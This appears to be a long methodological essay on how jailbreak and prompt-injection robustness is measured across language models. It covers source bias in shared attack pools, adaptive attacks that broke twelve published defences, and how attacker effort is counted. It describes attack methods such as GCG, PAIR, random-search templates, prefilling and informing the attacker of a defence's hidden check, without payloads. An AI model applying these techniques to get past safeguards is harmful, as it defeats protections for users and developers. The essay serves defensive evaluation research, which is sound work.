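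The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) excludes any model used to create attacks or tune attack settings, on the grounds that testing it would be unfair. It includes a result for Qwen2.5-7B, but warns that the measured drop in safety under attack may be too large because Qwen2.5-7B was one of three models used to compare attack settings. Excluding the source model deals with the most obvious bias, but models related to it remain in the comparison unless testers exclude them too, and models unlike it may still look safer than they are.

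It is hard to predict how much it matters that two models are related. AutoTrust, one of the five models that received the inputs altered in attacks on Jev, is partly distilled from the same version of Jev that Lan and colleagues attacked. The attacks succeeded on AutoTrust 12.5% of the time, the lowest rate of the five, even though its relation to Jev would suggest an unusually high rate. AutoTrust also did well against the four methods that hardly searched at all, so it was probably just difficult to fool with this kind of edit.

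### A pool full of attacks on weak models

The injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on attack pools with many source models. Over three weeks, contestants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models, without knowing which model was which. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that called tools, 15 involved coding agents and eight involved agents that operated a graphical interface.

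For the rerun, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which gave them 2,679. They ran each attack once on all 13 models and on two more, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that answers without first reasoning at length. (Four models that can't read images received only the 2,449 attacks that didn't need a graphical interface.)

Most of the attacks in this pool were built on weak models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for 344 attacks and Nova 1 Premier for 315, while Claude Opus 4.5 accounted for only 44. The imbalance would have been much larger without the limit of nine, because contestants broke Gemini nearly 30 times as often as Opus.

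The organisers then calculated a transfer matrix, a table showing the success rate of attacks from each source model on each target model. Some rows were very different from others.

| Source model | Attacks in the pool | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
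| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

None of the attacks built on Qwen worked on Opus, whereas those built on Opus worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. A pool made up mostly of attacks built on weak models therefore makes strong models look more robust than they are. For example, Sonnet 4.5 would look nearly unbreakable if it were tested only on the Qwen attacks, even though the Opus attacks would show it to be quite easy to break.

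The organisers published a set of 95 attacks that succeeded on Qwen and did not transfer to any closed model. Anyone who used this set to rank the competition's models would find the closed ones almost perfectly robust, because the organisers had selected attacks that failed on them.

A different bias worked against Opus. For consistency, the organisers included the attacks built on each model in that model's test. Opus's overall attack success rate of 2.5% corresponds to about 67 successes. At least 22 of those, or about a third, came from the 44 attacks built on Opus, which made up under 2% of the pool. Without those 44 attacks, its rate would have been no more than about 1.7%.

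### How much the transfer matrix can show

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that can overcome strong safety training work on many models because they exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. That may be right, but the high rates in the Opus row could have other causes.

In the main competition, contestants broke Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and those scenarios were probably easier than average on other models too. Since the attacks built on Opus come from a narrower range of scenarios than those built on Gemini, the matrix doesn't show whether an attack succeeded because it was strong or because its goal was easy.

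The model recorded as an attack's source may also not be the one the contestant developed it on. Contestants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for another, which the organisers say may inflate the transfer rates. In one group of 63 nearly identical attacks from the same contestant, the wording worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If someone refined an attack on several weak models before trying it on Opus, it would be recorded as an Opus attack even though it had already been tested for transfer.

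The Opus set is also small. If its 44 attacks were independent, the margin of error on a rate near 50% would be about 15 percentage points either way. Attacks from the same few people are unlikely to be independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. It is still far too small to change the conclusion that Opus attacks transfer much better than Qwen attacks, but it may account for the differences between individual targets in the Opus row.

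Attacks could also transfer better between models in the same family. Apart from Opus's own attacks, only those built on Sonnet, another Claude model, worked on Opus more than 10% of the time. But Sonnet was also the second most robust Claude model in the competition, which may explain why its attacks transferred. Attacks built on Haiku, a third Claude model, worked on Opus at most 10% of the time, so belonging to the same family was not enough.

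Contestants could switch between models freely, so their effort was uneven. The organisers argue that this didn't determine the ranking. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, there was no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate, and the order stayed largely the same as attempts accumulated. These are reasonable checks, but counting people doesn't measure their skill or the hours they spent, and the 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity. GPT-5.1 was added only for the last wave, which probably helps explain why fewer attacks came from it than from GPT-5.

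Many attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the model they had originally worked against. The organisers reran each attack only once, so a failure could mean that the attack is unreliable or that it usually works and failed by chance. Qwen's 53% and Nova 1 Premier's 51% are too close to rank with much confidence.

Source bias can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the worst model live but not in the rerun. More of the attacks in the pool were built on Gemini than on any other model, which should have made it look worse. The mixture of scenarios is a more likely reason. Live attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a graphical interface and 8.9% when it called tools, and the organisers say the gap between Gemini and the other models would have shrunk substantially without the graphical scenarios. Only 230 of the 2,679 attacks in the pool came from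 those scenarios. The pool was also limited to nine attacks per scenario, so Gemini's most frequent failures had no more weight than rarer ones.

### New models and patched models

If a model is added after the attack pool is complete, the pool contains no attacks built on it. Other things being equal, it will look safer than models that contestants attacked directly. In the rerun, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks built on Gemini 2.5 Pro can't account for all of that gap. Even if all 344 of them had worked on it again, the success rate against it for the rest of the pool would still have been about 37%. Gemini 3 Pro seems harder to break with old attacks, but the rerun didn't test how it would have done with hundreds of contestants attacking it directly.

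For Kimi K2, the bias favoured the version that proved less robust, which makes the result more convincing. The attacks included 211 built on the version that reasons before answering, which was in the competition, and none built on the non-reasoning version, which was new. That should have given the non-reasoning version an advantage, but attacks succeeded on it 35% of the time, against 30% for the reasoning version. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning may have made Kimi more robust. If so, the five-point gap probably understates the benefit, although this is one pair of models and the organisers ran each attack only once.

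Developers can also make a model look safer by training it on the attacks in a pool or patching it to block them. The competition's organisers gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open models so that it could improve its defences. They gave the complete set only to the British and American government institutes for AI safety and standards.

This is a sensible use of the data, but it changes what a later rerun would measure. At least a third of the pool's successes on Opus came from attacks built on Opus, so a successor trained to resist just those 44 attacks could cut its score by a third or more. A developer that had received no data would get no such help. The attacks that first made Opus look worse would therefore bias the rerun in favor of its successor.

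Keeping attacks secret reduces the problem. The competition's organisers published their testing software without most of the attacks, and the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* withholds operational details partly to prevent developers from gaming the test. Secrecy can't help once an attack is widely known, and many of the jailbreaks in older collections already are.

### Targets that do worse than the source

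The model an attack was tuned on doesn't always come out as the least robust. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) tests the same four attack methods twice, once with each method tuned on the model under test and once with it tuned on Llama 3 8B and the attacks reused on other models. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded.

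| Method | Phi 4 Mini, direct | Phi 4 Mini, from Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 7B, direct | Qwen 2.5 7B, from Llama 3 | Llama 3 8B, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 97% | 29% | 96% | 72% | 70% |
| PGD | 40% | 23% | 68% | 51% | 13% |
| AutoDAN | 12% | 0% | 97% | 97% | 59% |
| PAIR | 33% | 41% | 57% | 66% | 25% |

Reusing attacks reversed the order of Phi and Llama under GCG, the method behind the suffixes that Zou and colleagues used on commercial chatbots. GCG broke Phi on 97 requests and Llama on 70 when the attacks were tuned on each model separately. When the researchers used the attacks tuned on Llama against Phi, they broke it on only 29 requests, so Phi appeared much more robust than Llama.

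Qwen, however, did worse than Llama on attacks tuned against Llama, with all four methods. A target can be weak enough to do worse than the source model despite the source's disadvantage. Source bias should have favoured Qwen, so this gap is stronger evidence that Qwen is less robust than Llama than an equal gap in the other direction would be that Qwen is more robust.

The researchers also scored all 100 requests, including those on which the attack had failed on Llama. This matters because an attack can be too weak for the source model but strong enough for another, and keeping only the attacks that succeeded on Llama would have left such cases out. *SoK* (2026), a study of jailbreaks and defences, also found that for several methods, including PAIR, the average success rate was higher on the target models than on the source models. It attributes this to cautious source models, which force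 the attacker to write more careful prompts that may still fail on the source but easily get past a less cautious target. This might be why PAIR's attacks from Llama did slightly better on Phi and Qwen than PAIR's direct attacks, though differences of eight or nine requests in 100 could also be chance.

AutoDAN's attacks built on Llama never worked on Phi, but Inpainting, the main method in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, broke Phi on all 100 requests. A tester who had only the AutoDAN results might have called Phi immune. Inpainting also had no access to Phi. A separate language model wrote 2,000 candidate prompts for each request, and the researchers tried them all. Another method, which made 2,000 random changes to the text of each request, also broke Phi on every request.

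So many attempts make the comparison with AutoDAN unequal, but the result still shows that the 0% reflected the choice of attack. The researchers found a similar but smaller gap on GPT-5, where they limited each method to 100 attacks per request. GCG attacks tuned on Llama succeeded on 4% of requests, and Inpainting succeeded on 53%.

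## What changes when the attack is adapted to each model?

An adaptive attack avoids much of the source bias of a shared pool because the attacker selects inputs that work well on the model under test. Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a loop in which the attacker proposes an input, tries it on the target, scores the response and revises the input. The methods differ mainly in how they produce the next input and how much access to the target they require.

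| Method | Where the next input comes from | What the attacker scores | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | A calculation of which changes should raise the score | How likely the target is to begin complying | The model's internals |
| Random search | Random changes to part of the text | How likely the target is to begin complying | Output probabilities |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacker model, retrained so that high-scoring inputs become more likely | The target's response, sometimes with its probabilities | Responses, sometimes probabilities |
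| Search with an attacker model | A language model that reads earlier attempts and their results | A rating of the target's response | Responses |
| Human experts | A person's judgement | The person's reading of the response | Responses |

The loop depends heavily on the score. An attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, so the search is little better than guessing. Nasr and colleagues' automated search therefore used one language model to rate each response from 1 to 10 and another to write new inputs based on the ratings and responses. A badly chosen score can also mislead the search. One of their attacker models earned high scores by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers checked their successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

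A computer can run the loop on its own, adapting the inputs to each model. The attacker can also redesign the loop, for example by changing what it scores or what kind of input it tries. Such redesigns have often broken defences that seemed to hold.

### Image defences that passed the usual tests

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker. Some included a step that has no gradient, some added randomness, and some used such a long chain of calculations that the gradient became too small or too large to use. Ordinary gradient attacks stalled against these defences, but small changes to an image could still fool the classifier.

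The researchers adapted the attack to each obstacle. For example, they replaced a step that had no gradient with a smooth approximation, or averaged the gradient over many random draws. Six of the seven defences failed completely and one failed partially. Accuracy under attack fell to 5% or less for five of them. A classifier with intact gradients, trained on adversarial examples, still labelled 47% of the attacked images correctly.

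Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is failing for technical reasons. One sign is a white-box attack doing worse than a black-box one, because an attacker with full access to a model can do everything an outsider can. If attacks transferred from another model beat direct attacks on the target, the tester should suspect a flaw in the direct attacks before crediting the target with robustness.

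Two years later, nearly all new defences were published with a test against some adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took 13 of these defences from three major conferences and got around every one. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence without considering what the new defence required.

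Tramèr and colleagues initially expected one of the 13 defenses to survive because it seemed so well tested. It gave each label its own detector, which rejected images that did not seem to belong under that label. The developers had tested it with an attack that wasted effort raising the scores of several detectors, when it only needed to fool the detector for the label the classifier had chosen. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong label at a time, and accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. Doubling the number of steps and adding fresh starts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so nearly all of the drop came from changing what the attack optimized rather than from searching longer.

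They sum up the problem in what they call an informal "no-free-lunch theorem". For any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust. They conclude that people must design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence, and that no automated tool can test robustness comprehensively. (AutoAttack, the best such tool at the time, only partly broke two defences that they broke completely.)

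### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied the same approach to language models. Their paper first appeared in October 2025 and was included in the 2026 USENIX Security conference. They chose 12 published defences of four types. Most had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates, measured with fixed sets of old attacks or with automated attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defence.

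| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| A separate model that filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | About 90% or more, but 71% for PIGuard |
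| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON, Data Sentinel | Up to 95% for MELON, over 80% for Data Sentinel |

Data Sentinel's figure measures how accurately the hijacked model did the attacker's task in place of the user's, so it is not quite a success rate. For several of the other defenses, the researchers also had results from static attacks for comparison. These attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

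An attack can succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. The automated search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about this check, and 95% of the time when the researchers told the attacker model how MELON worked.

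The automated attacks were not especially long. In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacker model had 160 attempts at each case, split into 32 sessions of five. The search attack could query the target up to 800 times, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The researchers think running several searches in parallel would have helped more than extending a single one.

More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes in a red-teaming competition, where participants attack a system to find its weaknesses. Each of the 40 challenges had its own combination of model, task and possible defence. Participants broke all of them, although they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. They could watch the agent work and revise their attacks.

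Human participants and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. The participants collectively succeeded on all 29, and the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the participants, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario while the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

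### From comparing defences to comparing models

These results do not rank the 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences and picked whichever attack seemed most likely to work on each, and they say that the numbers are not necessarily comparable. PIGuard's 71% therefore does not prove that it is a better defence than Circuit Breakers, which was tested with a different attack on a different task.

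Their results for four models with no added defence are more useful for comparing models. They ran the same search on each model, using 80 cases from AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection against agents. The table gives the share of cases in which each attack succeeded, first for AgentDojo's fixed attack and then for the search.

| Model | Fixed attack | Search, up to 800 queries | Median queries to first success |
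|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The clearest comparison is between Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, which is the same model with extra training to resist injections. The training seems to have made the model seven times as robust against the fixed attack, but nearly all of that advantage disappears against the search. The median number of queries rose from 14 to 37, while the number of cases in which the attacker eventually succeeded hardly fell.

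The fixed attack's failure against GPT-5 Mini showed only that this particular attack didn't work. GPT-5 Mini did resist the search better than the other three models, though the researchers expect a larger budget would overcome it too. The median leaves out failed searches, so it understates how much harder GPT-5 Mini was to attack.

### A different attack for each model

The search in Nasr and colleagues' experiment stayed the same while its outputs changed. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) tailored the method itself to each model, though not to each request. It used 50 harmful requests and counted a success only if GPT-4, as judge, gave the answer the highest possible harmfulness score.

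They began with a general template, a fixed text into which they could insert any request. For some models, they also used random search to find a string to add at the end. If that was not enough, they changed the template or started the search from a string that had already worked on an easier request.

| Target model | Success with the general template | Success with the final attack | What the final attack added |
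|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | Nothing |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0% | 100% | Random search with a better starting point |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% | A new template and random search |
| R2D2 | 8% | 100% | A different kind of template and random search |

The researchers developed the general template by testing it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results in the second column show source bias. Someone who tested all four models with only this template would have concluded that GPT-3.5 Turbo had no defence and that two of the others were perfectly robust.

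The available attacks also depended on the attacker's access to the model. Anthropic doesn't reveal its models' output probabilities, so the researchers couldn't run the random search on Claude. Attacks transferred from GPT-4 worked on every request for Claude 3 Sonnet but on none for Claude 3 Opus. However, Anthropic let users write the beginning of the model's answer, and the researchers used this feature to succeed on every request for Opus as well. The results therefore partly reflect Anthropic's interface rather than the model.

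R2D2 is the most instructive of these models because its developers trained it specifically to resist attacks. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced the model, which was repeatedly attacked during training with the gradient method GCG and taught to refuse the resulting prompts. Afterwards GCG succeeded only 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two Llama 2 models, so R2D2 looked about five times as robust.

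The training helped less against other attacks. In *HarmBench*'s own tests, success rates reached 48% and 61% with two methods in which a language model rewrites the request. *HarmBench* itself suggests that developers may need to train on several different kinds of attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues then noticed that R2D2 had learned to refuse inputs with a particular structure, a request followed by an odd string. They switched to a template with a different structure, which succeeded on 90% of requests by itself and on all of them with random search. The same template worked less well on Llama 2. (*HarmBench* used other requests and another judge, so the size of the jump from 5.9% to 100% is only approximate.)

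A success rate of 100% on almost every model is strong evidence that none of them was secure, but it doesn't show which was hardest to break. The models differed in how much work the attack took. For example, it succeeded on Claude 2.0 within 10 restarts but needed up to 100 on Claude 2.1. The GPT-4 judge also wrongly counted some of Claude 2.1's answers as harmful, so the true success rate on that model was probably below 100%.

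### Adaptation or just more attempts?

An adaptive attacker usually makes many attempts, while a static test often allows only one, so some of the difference in success rates could come from repetition alone. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tried to separate the effect of repetition from that of adaptation. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks an agent by supplying some of the text the agent reads. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees how the target responded in each, while the target starts afresh every round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target, in 945 contests overall.

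| Target model | Broken in the first round | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at round 15. Jain and colleagues reported slightly higher rates, 8.3% to 19.0%, in an earlier abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, but the pattern was the same. A test that stopped after one round would have found almost no difference between the three models. After 15 rounds, Gemini looks weaker than the other two, although the gap between Opus and GPT-5.4 is small enough to be chance.

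The table alone doesn't prove that the attackers learned from earlier attempts. Fifteen independent attempts that each succeed 1% of the time would succeed at least once in about 14% of contests, close to Gemini's 16.8%. To test for learning, the researchers ran a control on three scenarios. Every attacker got 15 attempts, but only some could see their earlier attempts and the target's responses. Attackers with this history won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers without it won none. The sample is small, but the difference is very unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that the attackers succeeded because of the feedback rather than the number of attempts.

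The loop also works better when the target's context doesn't include the earlier rounds. In a separate test with an Opus attacker, the success rate fell from 57% to 31% when both the attacker and the target had access to those rounds. Real attackers can often open a new session for each attempt, so the 57% figure is relevant to them.

Adaptive attackers found different weaknesses in different models. In one scenario, the attacker tried to extract a password the agent was supposed to keep secret. This worked in 30 of 60 contests against Opus, six against GPT-5.4 and three against Gemini. In another, the attacker used forged instructions to get a paper accepted. This worked in 26 of 60 contests against Gemini, one against GPT-5.4 and none against Opus. The researchers had picked these scenarios for a closer look because the first results differed so much, but the differences persisted in the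 new contests.

Jain and colleagues also replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests without changing them. These inputs worked on the original target in 67% of trials, but on the other two models in only 12%. The source bias therefore returned when the attacks were not adapted. Inputs developed against GPT-5.4 succeeded on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed against Gemini succeeded on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

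Human experts can produce an even larger change. In January 2025 CAISI reported a test of an agent running an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded model resisted known injections much better than the previous version. CAISI's staff worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks against it on one set of user tasks, then tried them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

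Setting tasks aside was useful because it kept the team from choosing attacks that just happened to work on the final test tasks. The new attacks also worked in three simulated environments they weren't designed for. But the team adapted its attacks only to the upgraded model. The test therefore showed that the 11% was badly misleading, but it didn't show whether a determined attacker would find the upgraded model any harder to break than its predecessor.

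### Can a tailored attack be a fair test?

If every model faces a different attack, a difference in success rates may come from the attackers instead of the models. A team might understand one model better, happen to have a good idea, or give up too early on a model it expects to be strong. Rando and colleagues observe that attacks on language models are increasingly improvised and dependent on people. They add that companies often update their models without notice, which can make results impossible to repeat.

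Nasr and colleagues' competition gives this objection some support. The three people who attempted all 29 scenarios had clearly different success rates, and the effort they spent varied between scenarios. Some results were also odd, such as attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeding in 43.7% of attempts with the Spotlighting defence but 28.8% without it. The defence might have made the model weaker, but it seems at least as likely that the two challenges attracted different people or that some participants kept resubmitting attacks that worked.

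Automated attackers also differ in skill. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, the three attacker models together found between 1.7 and 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker alone, though they had three times as many contests. An attacker model may refuse to write some attacks, which makes every target look safer.

An adaptive attack can also be weak. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, a defence that leaves the model unchanged and restricts its actions with fixed rules. Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack the researchers then wrote specifically for Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This may mean that fixed rules are hard to get around, or that one handwritten attack, tested on one small model, was too weak.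 The paper leaves the question open and notes that a stronger attack, one that uses gradients, has yet to be tried.

The usual reply is that testers can standardise the procedure even when they can't standardise the attack. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* distinguishes "adaptive" attacks, which a person designs for one defence, from "adapting" attacks, in which a fixed method adjusts itself using the target's responses. In the paper's own adapting method, an attacker model writes inputs, a judge scores the target's answers, and the attacker model is trained to prefer the inputs that scored higher. The researchers used this method, without redesigning it, on ordinary models, specially hardened ones and a commercial model behind a filter whose workings they didn't know. They gave nearly all the rival methods the same limit of 512 responses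 from the target per request.

Testers can also standardise the conditions for human attackers, as the organisers did in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that contestants broke every model at least once, but the models differed sharply in robustness. So adaptive testing doesn't necessarily produce a 100% attack success rate against every model.

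This reply is correct but incomplete, because a standard procedure can also have a source bias. Andriushchenko and colleagues combined a general template, random search and an improved starting point. The same procedure, adapting its inputs to each target, succeeded on every request for five Llama and Gemma models but on only 12% for R2D2. A tester who stopped there would have judged R2D2 by far the most robust of the six. But the procedure suited the other models better, and a different template alone would have succeeded on 90% of requests against R2D2.

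Andriushchenko and colleagues recommend testing each model with a variety of static and adaptive methods, because none of their methods worked well enough on every model. If a tester runs the same set of methods on every model and counts the most successful attack on each, a poor match between one method and one model distorts the comparison less. The set can still miss a weakness that an expert would find.

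The need for an expert may become less of an obstacle. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write working attacks on published image defences without help, a task it considered hard but feasible for the models of the time. If a model can do this reliably, testers could use it against every target and let it redesign the attack for each one. They would still have to check that the attacking model wasn't better at attacking some targets than others, for instance because it had more information about them.

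## How can attackers' effort be made equal across models?

Testers who run the same adaptive procedure on every model still have to decide how much effort to spend on each one. If an attacker spends ten minutes on one model and a week on another, the results are weak evidence of which is harder to break. Testers can give every model the same attack budget, but a budget can be measured in several units, and budgets that are equal in one unit are often unequal in another.

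| Unit | What it counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Inputs sent to the target | Work the attacker does between attempts |
| Tokens | Text processed, in the word fragments models use | Larger models do more work per token |
| Computation | Arithmetic done by the target, attacker model and judge | Human work |
| Money | What the attacker pays | Price differences unrelated to robustness |
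| Expert hours | Time people spend looking for an attack | Their skill and what they already knew |

### Equal attempts, unequal effort

Attempts are the easiest unit of effort to count, but probably the most misleading. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random changes to 159 harmful requests and kept sending new versions of each until one worked. They needed about 6,000 attempts per request to succeed on 74% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they put a long text prepared in advance before every request, they needed 274. This cut the number of attempts by a factor of about 22, but the model had to process the long text every time, so the attack may have used more tokens.

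Attempts also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that N attempts count as N only if the attacker varies the input at random or the target or its defence responds at random. A tester who turns off a model's randomness and sends it the same text 100 times has made one attempt. Varying the text helps even when the randomness is on. With 500 attempts per request, Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests, depending on the model, by varying the text as by repeating it unchanged.

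Each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes, then after 100 attempts per goal it will credit the attacker with about 63% of the goals, even if no attack worked. Nguyen and colleagues sent the same unchanged requests many times and measured a success rate of 100% with a check that looked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model judged the answers, and 42% in an informal review by hand.

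Measuring effort in money is closer to what an attacker cares about. Hughes and colleagues paid $9 to make up to 100 attempts per request against GPT-4o, and succeeded on half the requests. Suppose another model is as easy to break but costs five times as much to use, so the same money buys 20 attempts instead of 100. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding on the cheaper model and an 18% chance on the more expensive one. The extra cost is a real obstacle, but it disappears if the developer cuts its prices, which is a problem for any ranking in dollars, such as FAR.AI's.

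### The cost of building an attack and the cost of using it

An attacker pays once to develop an attack and again each time it is used. If development costs D and each use costs u, the average cost over m uses is

D/m + u

If D = $1,000 and u = $0.10, a single use costs $1,000.10, but 10,000 uses cost an average of $0.20 per use. This is why a universal jailbreak is worth much more to an attacker than one that works on a single request.

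Testers who send a shared pool of attacks to several models usually count the effort of sending the attacks but not of tuning them. Suppose a tester spends $1,000 tuning 500 attacks on model A, then sends them to A and B at $0.10 each. By the usual count, the effort is equal, because each model faces 500 attempts at a total cost of $50. But the tester has also spent $1,000 looking for A's weaknesses and nothing looking for B's. The Charmer attack is an extreme case. In Lan and colleagues' benchmark, it queried Jev thousands of times per item and never queried Bosun.

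The tester can remove this imbalance by developing attacks against each model separately, with the same budget for each, or by using an attack that nobody developed on any particular model. Hughes and colleagues came close to the second option with random changes to the text, which they chose mainly by checking that people could still read it. But such an attack measures only how well each model resists random changes.

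### Putting different attacks on one scale

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL FLOPs to process L tokens, and working backwards through the model to find a gradient takes about another 4NL. The researchers compared three attacks, adding up the FLOPs used by the target, the judge and any attacker model.

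- **JailBroken** puts the request into a randomly chosen template. Each step costs one answer from the target and one verdict from the judge.
- **PAIR** has a second language model rewrite the request after reading the target's last answer and the verdict, so each step also includes that model's work.
- **GCG** is the gradient search behind Zou and colleagues' suffixes. Each step includes trying 128 candidate suffixes before asking for an answer. At the typical text lengths in the study, this search takes about 50 times as much computation as generating the answer.

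The attacks used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, with at most ten steps per request, and were all repeated with ten random seeds. The ten models were Tulu 3 8B at four stages of training, Qwen2.5 in three sizes, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL (a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training), and Qwen3-8B, which was used only for a transfer test.

The researchers drew a risk-compute curve for each combination of model and attack. For each limit on the number of steps, the curve shows the average computation spent per request and the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded. They summarised the curve with two numbers. The first, compute to 50% risk, is the average computation per request at the lowest limit where the attack succeeds on at least half the requests. If the attack didn't reach that share within ten steps, they recorded the value as infinite.

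Average efficiency is meant to measure an attacker's success per unit of computation. The formula divides the area under the curve by the largest average computation, which would give an average success rate with no unit. The published values are per teraFLOP (a trillion FLOPs), so they seem to include a further division by computation. The measure is useful when an attack never reaches 50% success. Neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50% on Tulu 3 after its first stage of fine-tuning, but PAIR was seven times as efficient as GCG.

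The three sizes of Qwen2.5 show what a count of steps can miss.

| | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, success within ten steps | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| GCG, teraFLOPs to 50% | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| Templates, success within ten steps | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| Templates, teraFLOPs to 50% | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |

With GCG, the largest model took 20 times as much computation to break as the smallest, but with templates it took only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against attacks that need a lot of computation and poorly against those that need little. However, much of the 20-fold increase comes from measuring effort in computation. The largest model, at 7B, has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each candidate GCG tries on it takes about 15 times as much computation, even if the model is no better at refusing. This effect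 is smaller for the template attack because much of its computation goes to running the judge, which is the same size whatever the target.

In the comparison of Qwen3-4B with its safety-trained version, the order of the two models depends on the attack.

| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on SafeRL | TeraFLOPs to 50%, Qwen3-4B | TeraFLOPs to 50%, SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189.0 |
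| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |

The safety training helped against PAIR, made little difference against templates and left the model much weaker against GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the developers trained SafeRL on attacks written in ordinary language, while GCG produces strings unlike anything in that training. Against PAIR, the original Qwen3-4B was more robust at low budgets and SafeRL was more robust at higher ones. Breaking SafeRL with templates took about five times as much effort for harassment, the hardest category of harm, as for cybercrime, the easiest.

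The order of robustness can also stay the same across attacks. Tulu 3 was most robust to all three attacks after fine-tuning on example answers, and weaker after the later stages of preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. PAIR's success rate rose from 42% to 75% and then 79% over these stages. Meade and colleagues had found preference-trained models much harder to jailbreak than fine-tuned ones, so the effect probably depends on the details of training.

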